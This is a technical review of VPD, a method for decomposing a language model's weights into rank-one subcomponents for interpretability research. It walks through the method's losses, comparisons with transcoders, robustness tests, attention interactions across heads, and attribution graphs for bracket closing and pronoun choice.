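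f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂),

where f(x | S) is the output on x when we keep only the components in S. One set of weights therefore explains both inputs. We could add more inputs until we had explained a whole behaviour, such as closing brackets, and eventually perhaps the entire model.

### How VPD works

VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and its masks, m = g + (1 − g)r, where g is the causal importance. As well as drawing r at random, it runs the network with values of r found by gradient ascent, which moves each r in the direction that increases the KL divergence from the original output and clips it to between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has a mask of 1 whatever the value of r, so the search can't ablate it. *Paper Summary*, from Goodfire, the company that developed VPD, describes this as a stress test of both the subcomponents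 and the predicted importances.

Starting a new search for every batch of texts would take too long, so Bushnaq and colleagues carry the values of r over from batch to batch and update them three times per training step. Because the texts keep changing, this favours masks that damage the model's output on many different texts. The shortcut could fail if the search got stuck, so for evaluation they start a new search on each batch and take more steps.

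Half of the reconstruction loss still comes from random masks, mainly because training can stall early without them. SPD's layerwise loss required an extra run of the network for every matrix, so VPD masks a random selection of matrices in a single run.

SPD's subcomponents sum only approximately to the original weights. VPD puts the difference into a remainder component for each matrix,

Δ = W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ,

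so the total is exact by definition. A remainder can have any rank, which means that it could hide complicated computations. To prevent this, VPD fixes its causal importance at 0, so that the masks can always remove it, and penalizes the average of its squared entries.

Even a rank-one subcomponent can do two jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed some that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activations pointed along the read direction or the opposite way. The importance penalty gives no reason to split such a subcomponent, because at least one of the two halves would be needed wherever the whole is. VPD therefore adds a frequency penalty. If s_c is the sum of gᵖ for subcomponent c over the T tokens in a batch, the penalty is

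L_frequency = (1/T) Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c).

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 on 1,000 tokens adds 9,967 to the sum. Two subcomponents that each have an importance of 1 on 500 tokens add 8,969, so splitting the subcomponent reduces the penalty by 10 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by description length. An error in a frequently used subcomponent affects more tokens, so describing that subcomponent accurately enough takes more bits. But they chose the formula largely by trial and error, and they say nobody has a principled general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

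With the coefficients they used, the full loss is

L = 0.5 L_adversarial + 0.5 L_random + 0.0002 L_importance + 0.0001 L_frequency + 10⁷ L_remainder.

The first two terms are KL divergences from the original output. The importance term is SPD's penalty, Σ gᵖ, except that p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. The penalty for an importance of 0.1 therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.40, while the penalty for full importance stays at 1. Starting with a high p makes training easier, and lowering it pushes small importances all the way to zero.

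SPD gave each subcomponent its own small predictor of importance. VPD instead uses a single transformer to predict the importance of every subcomponent from the activations that enter all the decomposed matrices, including activations at later tokens. The transformer's listed dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as in the language model it was used on. The subcomponents sum to the original weights without this transformer, but we need it to find out which subcomponents matter on a given text.

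Bushnaq and colleagues also corrected a flaw in SPD that could produce slightly negative masks. This flaw had caused most of the splitting they saw in a toy network when the importance penalty was too strong.

### The decomposed model

In the four-layer model with 67 million weights, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million weights, but not the matrix that converts between tokens and vectors. Training took 400,000 steps and used about 13 billion tokens. They count a subcomponent as alive if its average causal importance is above one in a million, and as needed at a token if its importance there is above zero.

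| Layer | Subcomponents offered | Alive | Needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

On average, the model needs 2.1 per cent of the living subcomponents to process a token, or between eight and nine per matrix. The original matrices can have a rank of up to 768, so the subcomponents give a much shorter description of what the model uses at one token.

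Bushnaq and colleagues measured the model's average cross-entropy loss in predicting the next token to check how much of its ability these subcomponents preserve. They left out the remainders in every test of the decomposed model. A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7 per cent for the correct token, and a loss of 3.02 to 4.9 per cent.

| What they kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
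|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the compute recovered, which is the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss. With only the subcomponents whose importance is above zero, the model predicts text about as well as the original did 11.8 per cent of the way through training. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a small increase from the final loss means a large drop in compute recovered. For example, leaving out the remainders raises the loss by only 0.01 but reduces the compute recovered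 by almost 18 per cent.

Bushnaq and colleagues found only one other method with a published figure. Replacing the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature sparse autoencoder recovered 10 per cent. VPD recovers a similar share when it decomposes a whole model. However, the models differ enormously in size, and the comparison assumes that they were about equally far along their training curves.

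The result is better with random masks than with the needed subcomponents alone, which suggests that many supposedly unneeded subcomponents still do something useful. Part of the gap may come from the training objective, which includes random masks but not the case where only the needed subcomponents are kept. Bushnaq and colleagues left that case out because they found that including it makes almost perfect scores easy to reach without the decomposition capturing any more of the model's computation.

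### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also write to later layers. They replaced all four MLP blocks and measured how much the loss rose. When the transcoders were trained in the standard way, to reproduce the blocks' outputs, VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active parts. This was true whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP block, or the weights in all the active parts.

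The comparison favours VPD, because its training aims to reproduce the model's final output, and so does the test. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained transcoders on the final output too. They had to decide what each transcoder should read. It could receive clean activations from the original model, or activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. They also trained some transcoders one layer at a time, with the rest of the model unchanged. These are the increases in loss for per-layer transcoders:

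| Method | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5, with earlier errors |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2, on clean activations |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99, all four together |
| VPD, importance above 0 | – | 0.32–0.42 in all three tests |

VPD loses its overall advantage over transcoders when they are trained with the same objective and tested under the conditions they were trained in. With clean activations and 16 active features per layer, for example, the transcoders raise the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. The transcoders' performance collapses when the conditions change, which suggests that they learned to compensate for particular errors rather than to reproduce each block's computation. Cross-layer transcoders have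 the same problem.

VPD's stability is an advantage, but it may not come entirely from decomposing weights. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, VPD trains with random selections of masked matrices, so its training already included conditions like those in all three tests. Each transcoder was trained under only one set of conditions. Training transcoders on a mixture of these conditions would help separate the effect of varied training from the effect of decomposing the model's own weights.

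### Can we interpret the subcomponents?

The subcomponents of the small model often respond to recognizable kinds of text. To measure this, Bushnaq and colleagues showed another language model several passages on which a subcomponent was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. This should be easy if the active passages have something in common. Random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

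VPD's scores improved greatly when Bushnaq and colleagues counted a subcomponent as active only if its importance was above 0.1. The scores were then about as high as those of transcoders with standard training, and higher than those of transcoders trained on the final output. The threshold seems reasonable because removing the subcomponents below it raises the loss by only 0.01. But the improved scores leave out some subcomponent activations that the method counts as needed.

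The results don't yet carry over to larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one matrix in each of three models and ran a similar odd-one-out test with five passages.

| Model | Matrix | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | MLP input, layer 0 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MLP output, layer 13 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
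| Qwen-3-8B | Attention output, layer 17 | 0.22 | 0.57 |

VPD was at or near chance on the two larger models, even with a threshold of 0.1. Cao and colleagues also tried to change one feature of a matrix's output by deleting the subcomponents that seemed to affect it most. With VPD, this was no more selective than deleting random subcomponents.

Poor tuning may explain some of this. Cao and colleagues used the same importance penalty on all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues warn that its strength often needs adjusting for each new model. Cao and colleagues also trained on only 2 billion tokens, compared with 13 billion for the small model. But their conclusions didn't change when they adjusted the penalty automatically during training, so tuning it is unlikely to be enough.

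Their own method learns a set of activation features and uses each one to switch a rank-one component on or off. It trains the active components to reproduce the matrix's output directly, so the training signal doesn't pass through all the later layers. Adding this objective to VPD raised its scores slightly, but its scores on the larger models were still only 0.25 and 0.24.

Cao and colleagues argue that a transcoder is also a form of parameter decomposition, because each of its features has a read direction and a write direction. But neither transcoders nor Cao and colleagues' method requires that the components sum to the original weights or that we can remove the inactive ones in any combination. The higher scores therefore show that the components are easier to interpret, not that they are more faithful to the original network.

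### Feature splitting and repeated runs

VPD's removal requirement discourages the feature splitting that happens in transcoders with larger dictionaries, although the frequency penalty might seem to encourage it. The output goes wrong if narrow pieces of one mechanism stay on when they aren't needed.

To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, the same, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs, and sparsity and reconstruction quality were roughly constant. These totals are lower than 9,972 because they counted only subcomponents that were active at least once per million tokens here. When they gave transcoders a dictionary eight times as large, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion.

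This is good evidence that spare capacity doesn't determine how finely VPD divides the model. It doesn't show that the division is correct, because the strength of the penalties could still affect the division.

They also looked for parts of the smaller decompositions that had split in the larger ones, counting two parts as a match if the cosine similarity of their write directions was above 0.5. In the per-layer transcoders, 57 per cent of the features in the smaller dictionary had more than one match in the larger one, compared with 2.7 per cent of VPD's subcomponents. The VPD figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it seems, because subcomponents from different VPD runs are often not very similar, and many may have had no match at all.

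Runs with different random seeds show this more clearly. Bushnaq and colleagues took each part from one run, found the most similar part in another, and averaged the similarities.

| Parts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, standard training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, standard training | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
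| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD subcomponents in groups | 0.32 |

The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions, so the similarity of whole subcomponents is bound to be low. It is still far above the 0.01 before training, but it means that VPD doesn't find the same set of parts each time.

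Some of this variation could be harmless. When a mechanism needs several subcomponents, there may be many equally good ways to choose them, as with the identity matrix that SPD decomposed. If so, grouping the subcomponents should make the runs agree more closely. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped those that tend to be needed at the same tokens, merging pairs as long as this shortened the total description. This raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. They say they didn't tune the grouping carefully, and it can't connect subcomponents that work together at different tokens.

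They also suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions, and they consider faithfulness more important than agreement between runs. That priority is reasonable, but if valid decompositions can differ this much, we can't call a subcomponent *the* mechanism for a behaviour just because one run found it.

### How much robustness is enough?

The case that the decomposition is faithful depends on how well it withstands the search for damaging masks. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on 128 texts of 512 tokens each and required the search to use the same masks on every text.

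| Search steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, the divergence under random masks was about 0.24 at the end of training, and Goodfire reports about 67.2 when all the model's weight matrices are set to zero. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,277. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore much worse than random guessing. It confidently predicts the wrong tokens, even though the masks weaken only subcomponents that the predictor doesn't mark as fully needed.

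Training against damaging masks helps. In a version trained without them, the loss was considerably higher when the masks removed most of each unneeded subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues also report that a search for damaging masks could make such decompositions perform worse than random guessing. They consider this unacceptable, but VPD also performs worse than random guessing if the search is long enough.

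They argue that perfect robustness would be too strict, because a network in superposition can contain more circuits than neurons. Circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little noise to the output, and normally this noise mostly cancels. The example of 1,000 components that each change a score by 0.1 could describe such a network. An unlimited search could remove every circuit whose noise is negative and keep the rest, which would raise the score by 50. We would then have to call all 1,000 circuits necessary, so the explanation of the input would no longer be short.

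Bushnaq and colleagues admit that the unused circuits affect the output slightly, so an explanation that leaves them out is mostly but not completely faithful. They propose to judge robustness by the changes we might actually make. If we removed a model's knowledge of biology, for example, the masks we chose would be very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text. Even if they did, the edit would go wrong only on that text.

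This is a good reason not to demand perfect robustness, but it doesn't explain the measured failures. Noise should differ from text to text, so Bushnaq and colleagues made the search use the same masks on every text to keep it from exploiting the noise in any one of them. By their reasoning, masks that ruin the output on 128 texts together point to a systematic fault in the decomposition. The search can adjust tens of thousands of masks, though, so it may still have fitted peculiarities of those texts. Applying the same masks to new texts would test this. If the damage mostly disappeared, noise would be a plausible explanation, but if it remained, the decomposition would have marked important computations as unneeded.

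Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much greater robustness is possible, and they leave open whether the current decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations of single inputs. The relevant masks for combining explanations keep the subcomponents that one text needs together with those that other texts need, and are neither random nor the worst possible. Among other improvements, they suggest concentrating the adversarial search on these masks.

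## Attention computations spread over several heads

Attention is a hard test for any method that looks for mechanisms without a fixed location, because the computation runs between two tokens and may involve several heads, each with its own nonlinear step. Bushnaq and colleagues used their VPD decomposition to study three attention behaviours in layer 1, the second of four layers in their small language model.

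### How heads can share a job

For each token, an attention head multiplies the residual stream vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each with 128 numbers in this model. The head scores every token up to the current one by taking the dot product of the current token's query with that token's key. It applies softmax to the scores to get weights, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the tokens' values. It then multiplies this sum by a fourth matrix, the output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream.

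Later layers receive only the sum of the attention heads' outputs, and sometimes only that sum can be interpreted. Studying heads one at a time can therefore be insufficient, although it is a natural approach because each head has its own softmax and so its own attention pattern.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of research notes, describes a toy task made up of rules such as "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4". Suppose another rule is to predict 5 if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 2. What a head copies depends only on the token it attends to, so a head that attends to 0 copies the same information in both cases. When small transformers had to learn more of these conflicting rules than they had heads, they spread each rule over at least two heads. The researchers called this attention-head superposition.

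They later became less sure of the name. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes how just two heads can follow a large number of conflicting rules without error. The first head attends to the current token and raises the probability of 4 after a 1, or of 5 after a 2. The second head attends to 0 if there is one, and then adds nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output. Neither head follows any of the rules by itself. (Trained models mix the two roles, with each head taking some of the rules.)

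Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives a clearer case with a second toy model, trained to do the work of five ideal heads using only two. The model arranged the five heads much as features are arranged in ordinary superposition. However, the researchers gave this model the five attention patterns, so it only had to learn how to mix them.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues also found good evidence that computations are shared between heads in a real language model with 18 layers. They trained a transcoder for single layers, in which each feature moves between tokens along a weighted mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term "attention-head superposition" for something stronger than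 this sharing, where a layer spreads its computations over a smaller number of heads.

### The attention score as a sum over pairs

VPD decomposes the query matrix for all six heads together. The write direction u of a query subcomponent u vᵀ has 768 entries, 128 for each head, so one subcomponent can contribute to the queries of every head. Key subcomponents work the same way.

Let u_c^h be the part of u_c that belongs to head h. The head's query at position t and its key at an earlier position s are

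q = Σ_c (v_c·x_t) u_c^h and k = Σ_d (v_d·x_s) u_d^h,

where x_t is the residual stream vector at position t, c runs over the query subcomponents and d over the key subcomponents. The model also has to take account of how far apart the tokens are. It does this with rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. In the dot product only the difference between the positions matters, so we can describe the effect with a single rotation R_τ, where τ = t − s. Multiplying out q·R_τk gives the score:

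Z^h(t, s) = Σ_c Σ_d (v_c·x_t) × (u_c^h·R_τ u_d^h) × (v_d·x_s).

Each term belongs to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. The first and last factors measure how strongly the two tokens activate these subcomponents, and the middle factor measures how well the subcomponents match in head h at that distance. Layer 1 has 15 living query subcomponents and 48 living key ones, so each score is a sum of 720 terms, apart from the small remainders that VPD leaves.

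A two-dimensional example shows how the middle factor depends on distance. Suppose the rotation is 30 degrees per token and both write directions are (1, 0). The middle factor is then 0.87 for the previous token, 0.5 for the one before, 0 three tokens back and −0.5 four tokens back. If the two directions start 90 degrees apart, the factor can instead be largest three tokens back. A real head has many such planes that rotate at different speeds, so the same query subcomponent can match one key subcomponent best at nearby tokens and another best at distant tokens.

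The sum explains the scores but not each token's share of attention, because the softmax makes that share depend on every token's score. Adding 2 to one token's score multiplies its share relative to any other token's by 7.4, while adding 2 to every score leaves all the shares unchanged.

No query or key subcomponent in layer 1 lies in a single head, and most have some weight in all six. Bushnaq and colleagues treat this as only weak evidence of shared computation. VPD's importance penalty is also a reason for caution. If two heads both read from the direction v, their separate pieces add up to one rank-one matrix, and joining them lowers the penalty wherever both are needed, even if the heads use what they read for different purposes. We need to look at how the subcomponents interact to find out whether heads share a computation.

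### Two measures of interaction

The first measure, static interaction strength, comes almost entirely from the weights:

S(c, d, τ, h) = s_c s_d ‖v_c‖ ‖v_d‖ (u_c^h·R_τ u_d^h).

S includes the lengths of the read directions because doubling v and halving u would leave a subcomponent unchanged. Reversing both vectors would also leave it unchanged, so the sign of u is arbitrary by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use data to determine s_c, the sign of the average reading v_c·x on tokens where subcomponent c is causally important. A positive S means that the pair usually raises the attention score.

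To compare heads, they subtract each head's average strength and divide by its standard deviation. They argue that differences in scale between heads don't matter because each head has its own softmax. But while adding a constant to all of a head's scores leaves the softmax output unchanged, rescaling them does not. Scores of 2 and 0 give attention weights of 88 and 12 per cent, while scores of 0.2 and 0 give 55 and 45 per cent. The standardized measure can therefore show at which distances a pair is strongest within a head, but not how much the pair affects the head's attention.

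That requires the second measure, data-dependent interaction strength, which is the pair's term in the sum for Z on a particular text. We can subtract this term from the scores, apply the softmax again and see how the attention pattern changes.

### Attention to recent tokens

Many language models have a head that attends mainly to the previous token. Here, head 1 places about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, but several other heads in the layer also attend to it a good deal.

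Bushnaq and colleagues looked first at the query and key subcomponents with the largest weights, numbers 316 and 329 (Q316 and K329). They are also needed most often, on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens respectively. Both have their largest weights in head 1 and substantial weights in other heads. Their static interaction, in head 1 and in other heads, is strongly positive at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Since nearly every token needs both, the pair probably biases attention toward nearby tokens, whatever the text is about.

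To test this observation causally, Bushnaq and colleagues ablated query subcomponents and measured the average attention at each distance. Ablating Q316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query subcomponent had no visible effect, but this contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them matter on only a fraction of tokens and could hardly change an average over all tokens.

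Ablating Q316 also removes its interactions with every other key subcomponent, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of K329. Subtracting only the Q316–K329 term from the scores isolates the pair's effect. On the example prompts, this subtraction destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head that had a moderate or strong amount of it. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that one pair produces this attention across several heads. Neither test measures how the model's predictions depend on it.

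If several heads attend to the same token, they might copy the same information or different parts of it. Let W be the product of a head's output and value matrices, which maps what the head reads to what it writes. It has 768 rows and columns but a rank of at most 128. To compare what heads a and b read, Bushnaq and colleagues form M = WᵀW for each and calculate

⟨M_a, M_b⟩ / (‖M_a‖ ‖M_b‖),

where ⟨M_a, M_b⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The similarity is 1 if the heads read the same directions in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. Two random heads of this size would score about 0.14. The actual comparison gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more, and uses random matrices with the same weighting as its baseline.

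Among the five heads that seem to take part, the overlap in what they read was close to the random baseline or slightly below it, and the overlap in what they write was close to the baseline or slightly above it. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the heads may divide the work so that the layer can copy more than the 128 dimensions available to one head. They call the evidence weak, and we would also expect overlap near the random level if the heads were unrelated. The measure also covers everything these heads copy, because K329 is needed almost everywhere and so can't be used to pick out the relevant tokens.

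### Attention to punctuation and line breaks

Q316 also interacts with a second key subcomponent, K119. This one responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and", and is needed on 16 per cent of tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues call the behaviour previous syntax boundary movement. The distance at which it operates differs between heads:

| Head | Where the pair seems to direct attention |
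|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | Boundaries a few tokens back |
| 1 | The current token, if it is itself a boundary |
| 2 | Very recent boundaries, and only mildly |
| 3 | Certain kinds of boundary, usually nearby |
| 4 | Boundaries many tokens back |

This pair shows why a subcomponent on its own may be the wrong unit of analysis. Q316 helps find recent tokens when it interacts with K329 and boundaries when it interacts with K119. Both interactions contribute to the same heads. Someone studying each head separately would probably describe head 1 as a previous-token head and head 4 as a punctuation head, and miss that they share a query subcomponent.

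The evidence here is observational, consisting of the static strengths, the pair's contributions to attention on example prompts, and the tokens that K119 responds to. Bushnaq and colleagues do not report ablating K119. That test would be useful because ablating Q316 disturbs both behaviours at once.

This time they could study what the heads copy using only tokens where K119 is needed. Again the heads did not seem to read from very similar subspaces, but the subspaces they wrote to were somewhat more similar than those of random matrices. Information about the last boundary could help the model close a bracket, continue a list or detect whether it is inside a quotation. These uses are guesses, since the researchers did not trace what later layers do with the information.

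### "It is" and "there is"

The third behaviour depends much more on the text. Query subcomponent Q308 responds to "is", "seems", "remain" and other verbs that link a subject to a description, but it is usually causally important only when "it", "there", "here" or a related word comes before the verb. After "she" or "they", its causal importance is low even though its reading is often just as high.

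The sum over pairs explains the difference, because a high reading on the query side adds nothing to the score unless a matching key subcomponent is active on an earlier token. Q308 has two main partners. K218 responds to "it", and K485 responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Although both respond to "it", in one prompt containing "make it probable" only the pair with K218 picks out the "it".

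Neither pair detects grammatical relations precisely. A verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. These pairs are less widely spread across heads than the first two, acting mainly in head 3 and less in head 5, and the weights of Q308 are negligible elsewhere. Studying only head 3 would have revealed most of this behaviour, but not the two separate interactions behind it. When either key subcomponent is needed, the same four value subcomponents are the most likely to be needed too, so the two pairs probably copy much of the same information. A fifth value subcomponent is associated only with K485.

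Bushnaq and colleagues again relied on interaction strengths and selected examples. The importance values provide some causal information, because the network that predicts them was trained using ablations, but this information is about the model's output, not its attention. The earlier ablation test averaged over all tokens, so it would have missed a behaviour limited to a few phrases. A direct test would remove Q308 only in phrases such as "there is" and measure how strongly head 3 still attends to "there".

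Layer 1 may also be atypical. VPD found far fewer living subcomponents there than in any other layer, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that something is wrong with the layer's decomposition, partly because its MLP subcomponents interact unusually often. They also don't report whether these pairs appear in other VPD runs, which often find different subcomponents.

### Decomposing attention from activations

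Researchers had already found attention features that involve several heads by training sparse autoencoders on the output of attention layers. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that is active in questions starting with "Which". Three heads in layer 1 each accounted for more than 10 per cent of its variance, and together they moved information from "Which" to later tokens. But as Jermyn and colleagues point out, such features can't explain why the heads attended to "Which". Their own transcoders have the same limitation because they take the attention patterns from the original model.

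One way around this is to train a new attention layer with many simple heads to imitate the old one. Jermyn and colleagues tried this and found some interpretable heads, but couldn't get the training to work well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had more success. It replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000, of which 64 are active per token. Each new head writes along a single direction, and groups of 64 share their query and key weights. About a quarter of the new heads corresponded to a computation that the original model had spread over several heads. For instance, one that predicts a repeated "you" drew almost equally on two of the original induction heads.

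In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found new heads that specialize in arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three of them attend to the first number: one responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits from 4 to 6, and one to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 fits all three. But these heads learn their own queries and keys, so the original layer may work differently from its imitation, as with transcoders.

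Other methods keep the original weights but analyze query–key interactions one head at a time, so they can't join the parts of a mechanism that lie in different heads. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) applies singular value decomposition to a head's combined query–key matrix, on the idea that each pair of singular vectors may match one kind of query with one kind of key. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that attention scores in heads from a Pythia model generally came to depend on fewer of these pairs as training went on. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds interpretable subspaces shared by queries and keys for some semantic categories in large language models.

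Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give the closest counterpart to VPD's sum over pairs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They write the residual stream at both tokens as a sum of sparse autoencoder features and multiply out the attention score in the same way, so each term belongs to a pair of features. Their sum has extra terms for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Their analysis leaves out the effect of position, which Bushnaq and colleagues' pairs include. It also lists pairs separately for each head, whereas a single pair in Bushnaq and colleagues' analysis can account for attention in several heads.

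Kamath and colleagues have stronger causal evidence than Bushnaq and colleagues, and it comes from a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". Their analysis suggested that some heads find "Sally" partly through features for the names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed those features in the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to do this in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. When they held the attention patterns of the other heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that heads in later layers normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending. Bushnaq and colleagues have not yet shown that removing any of their three kinds of interaction changes what their model predicts.

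## Tracing and editing behaviour through weight components

The attention pairs in layer 1 help determine which tokens the model attends to, but a prediction depends on every layer. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore linked the subcomponents of their small language model into graphs that run from the input tokens to one predicted token. They also edited a subcomponent by hand to test whether the model's behaviour would change as intended.

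### How to build an attribution graph

Each node of an attribution graph is a subcomponent at one token position. Its activation is the reading a_c = v_c · x, where x is the vector that enters the weight matrix. An edge measures how much a source subcomponent c′ directly influenced a target c on this prompt:

attr(c′ → c) = (∂a_c/∂a_c′)* × a_c′ × g_c′.

The derivative measures how fast the target's reading changes with the source's. We multiply it by the source's reading and causal importance, so sources that aren't needed for the prompt drop out. The asterisk means that we block gradients at every other subcomponent, so the edge excludes influence that passes through other nodes. A direct edge can still skip layers, because layer 3 can read what layer 0 wrote to the residual stream.

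Even a simple prompt usually needs hundreds of subcomponents. To get a smaller graph, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the subcomponents fixed and learn new causal importances for a single prediction at a single position. The loss rewards a high probability for the predicted token and penalizes the importances. In plain pruning, each mask equals the corresponding importance. In adversarial pruning, the masks are random or come from a search for the most damaging ones, as in VPD's training.

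### Closing a bracket

In the text "< u , v >", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". Plain pruning leaves 14 subcomponents, which are enough to predict the bracket. In this graph, attention in layer 2 carries information about the opening bracket to "v", and MLP subcomponents in layers 2 and 3 use it to raise the closing bracket's score. But the graph fails completely under adversarial masks, and adversarial pruning keeps 158 subcomponents.

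Both graphs include the two MLP subcomponents with the largest direct effects on the output. Bushnaq and colleagues removed these two subcomponents from the original model, and separately removed the attention output subcomponents that the larger graph uses at "v".

| Removed from the original model | Probability of the closing bracket |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| MLP subcomponent in layer 3 | 0.158 |
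| MLP subcomponent in layer 2 | 0.243 |
| Both MLP subcomponents | 0.046 |
| Five attention outputs in layer 1 | 0.015 |
| Fourteen attention outputs in layer 2 | 0.02 |
| Two of the three attention outputs in layer 3 | 0.498 |

Without the two MLP subcomponents, the model tends to predict other delimiters, such as ")". It still seems to detect that a delimiter is open, but not that it is an angle bracket. This is good evidence that the two subcomponents have a specific role.

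The larger graph shows two attention steps in series. In layer 1, "v" attends to the opening bracket partly through the general preference for recent tokens and partly through the preference for punctuation. The information it receives helps trigger a query in layer 2 that is specific to opening delimiters. The ablation in layer 1 confirms that the prediction depends on what that layer writes at "v", although it doesn't isolate either preference.

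Bushnaq and colleagues also removed the five layer 1 outputs from the larger graph. The probability fell to 0.021 with adversarial masks but stayed at about 1 with plain masks. Removing the same outputs from the original model almost eliminates the prediction, so it would be wrong to conclude from the plain masks that these outputs don't matter. This result is a stronger argument for adversarial pruning than the failure of the small graph, because it includes a check on the unpruned model.

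The figure of 158 depends on how heavily the pruning penalizes importance, so it is not a count of the parts in a bracket-closing mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues chose different penalties for different graphs, and they couldn't work out what some of the subcomponents do.

### Choosing "her" or "his"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The two kinds of pruning again give very different graphs:

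| Pruning | Subcomponents | Plain masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

With plain masks, both graphs give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, presumably because they leave out subcomponents that support other words. A high score therefore doesn't show that a pruned graph is complete. The adversarial search took only four steps, so even the larger graph might do much worse under a longer search.

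The six subcomponents form two paths. The first carries the female gender of "princess" to the next token through attention in layer 3. The second responds to the verb "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun. Removing the last subcomponent of the first path from the original model changes its top prediction to "his".

For "The prince lost", adversarial pruning keeps 160 subcomponents, and 95 of them also appear at the same positions in the princess graph. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents from the plain prince graph, the model predicted "his". They suggest that "his" is the default unless the text contradicts it. The six-part graphs are useful for finding such hypotheses, but this test removes almost all of the model's other parts, so it is weak evidence about the full model.

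### Influence is not computation

An attribution graph records how strongly one part influenced another, but we can't use it to compute the model's output. Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b come from two subcomponents and both equal 1. The output is 1, and each subcomponent has an attribution of 1, so the attributions add up to twice the output. Removing either subcomponent reduces the output to zero, and so does removing both, but we can't work this out from the attributions. We would need the neuron's rule, which the graph doesn't contain.

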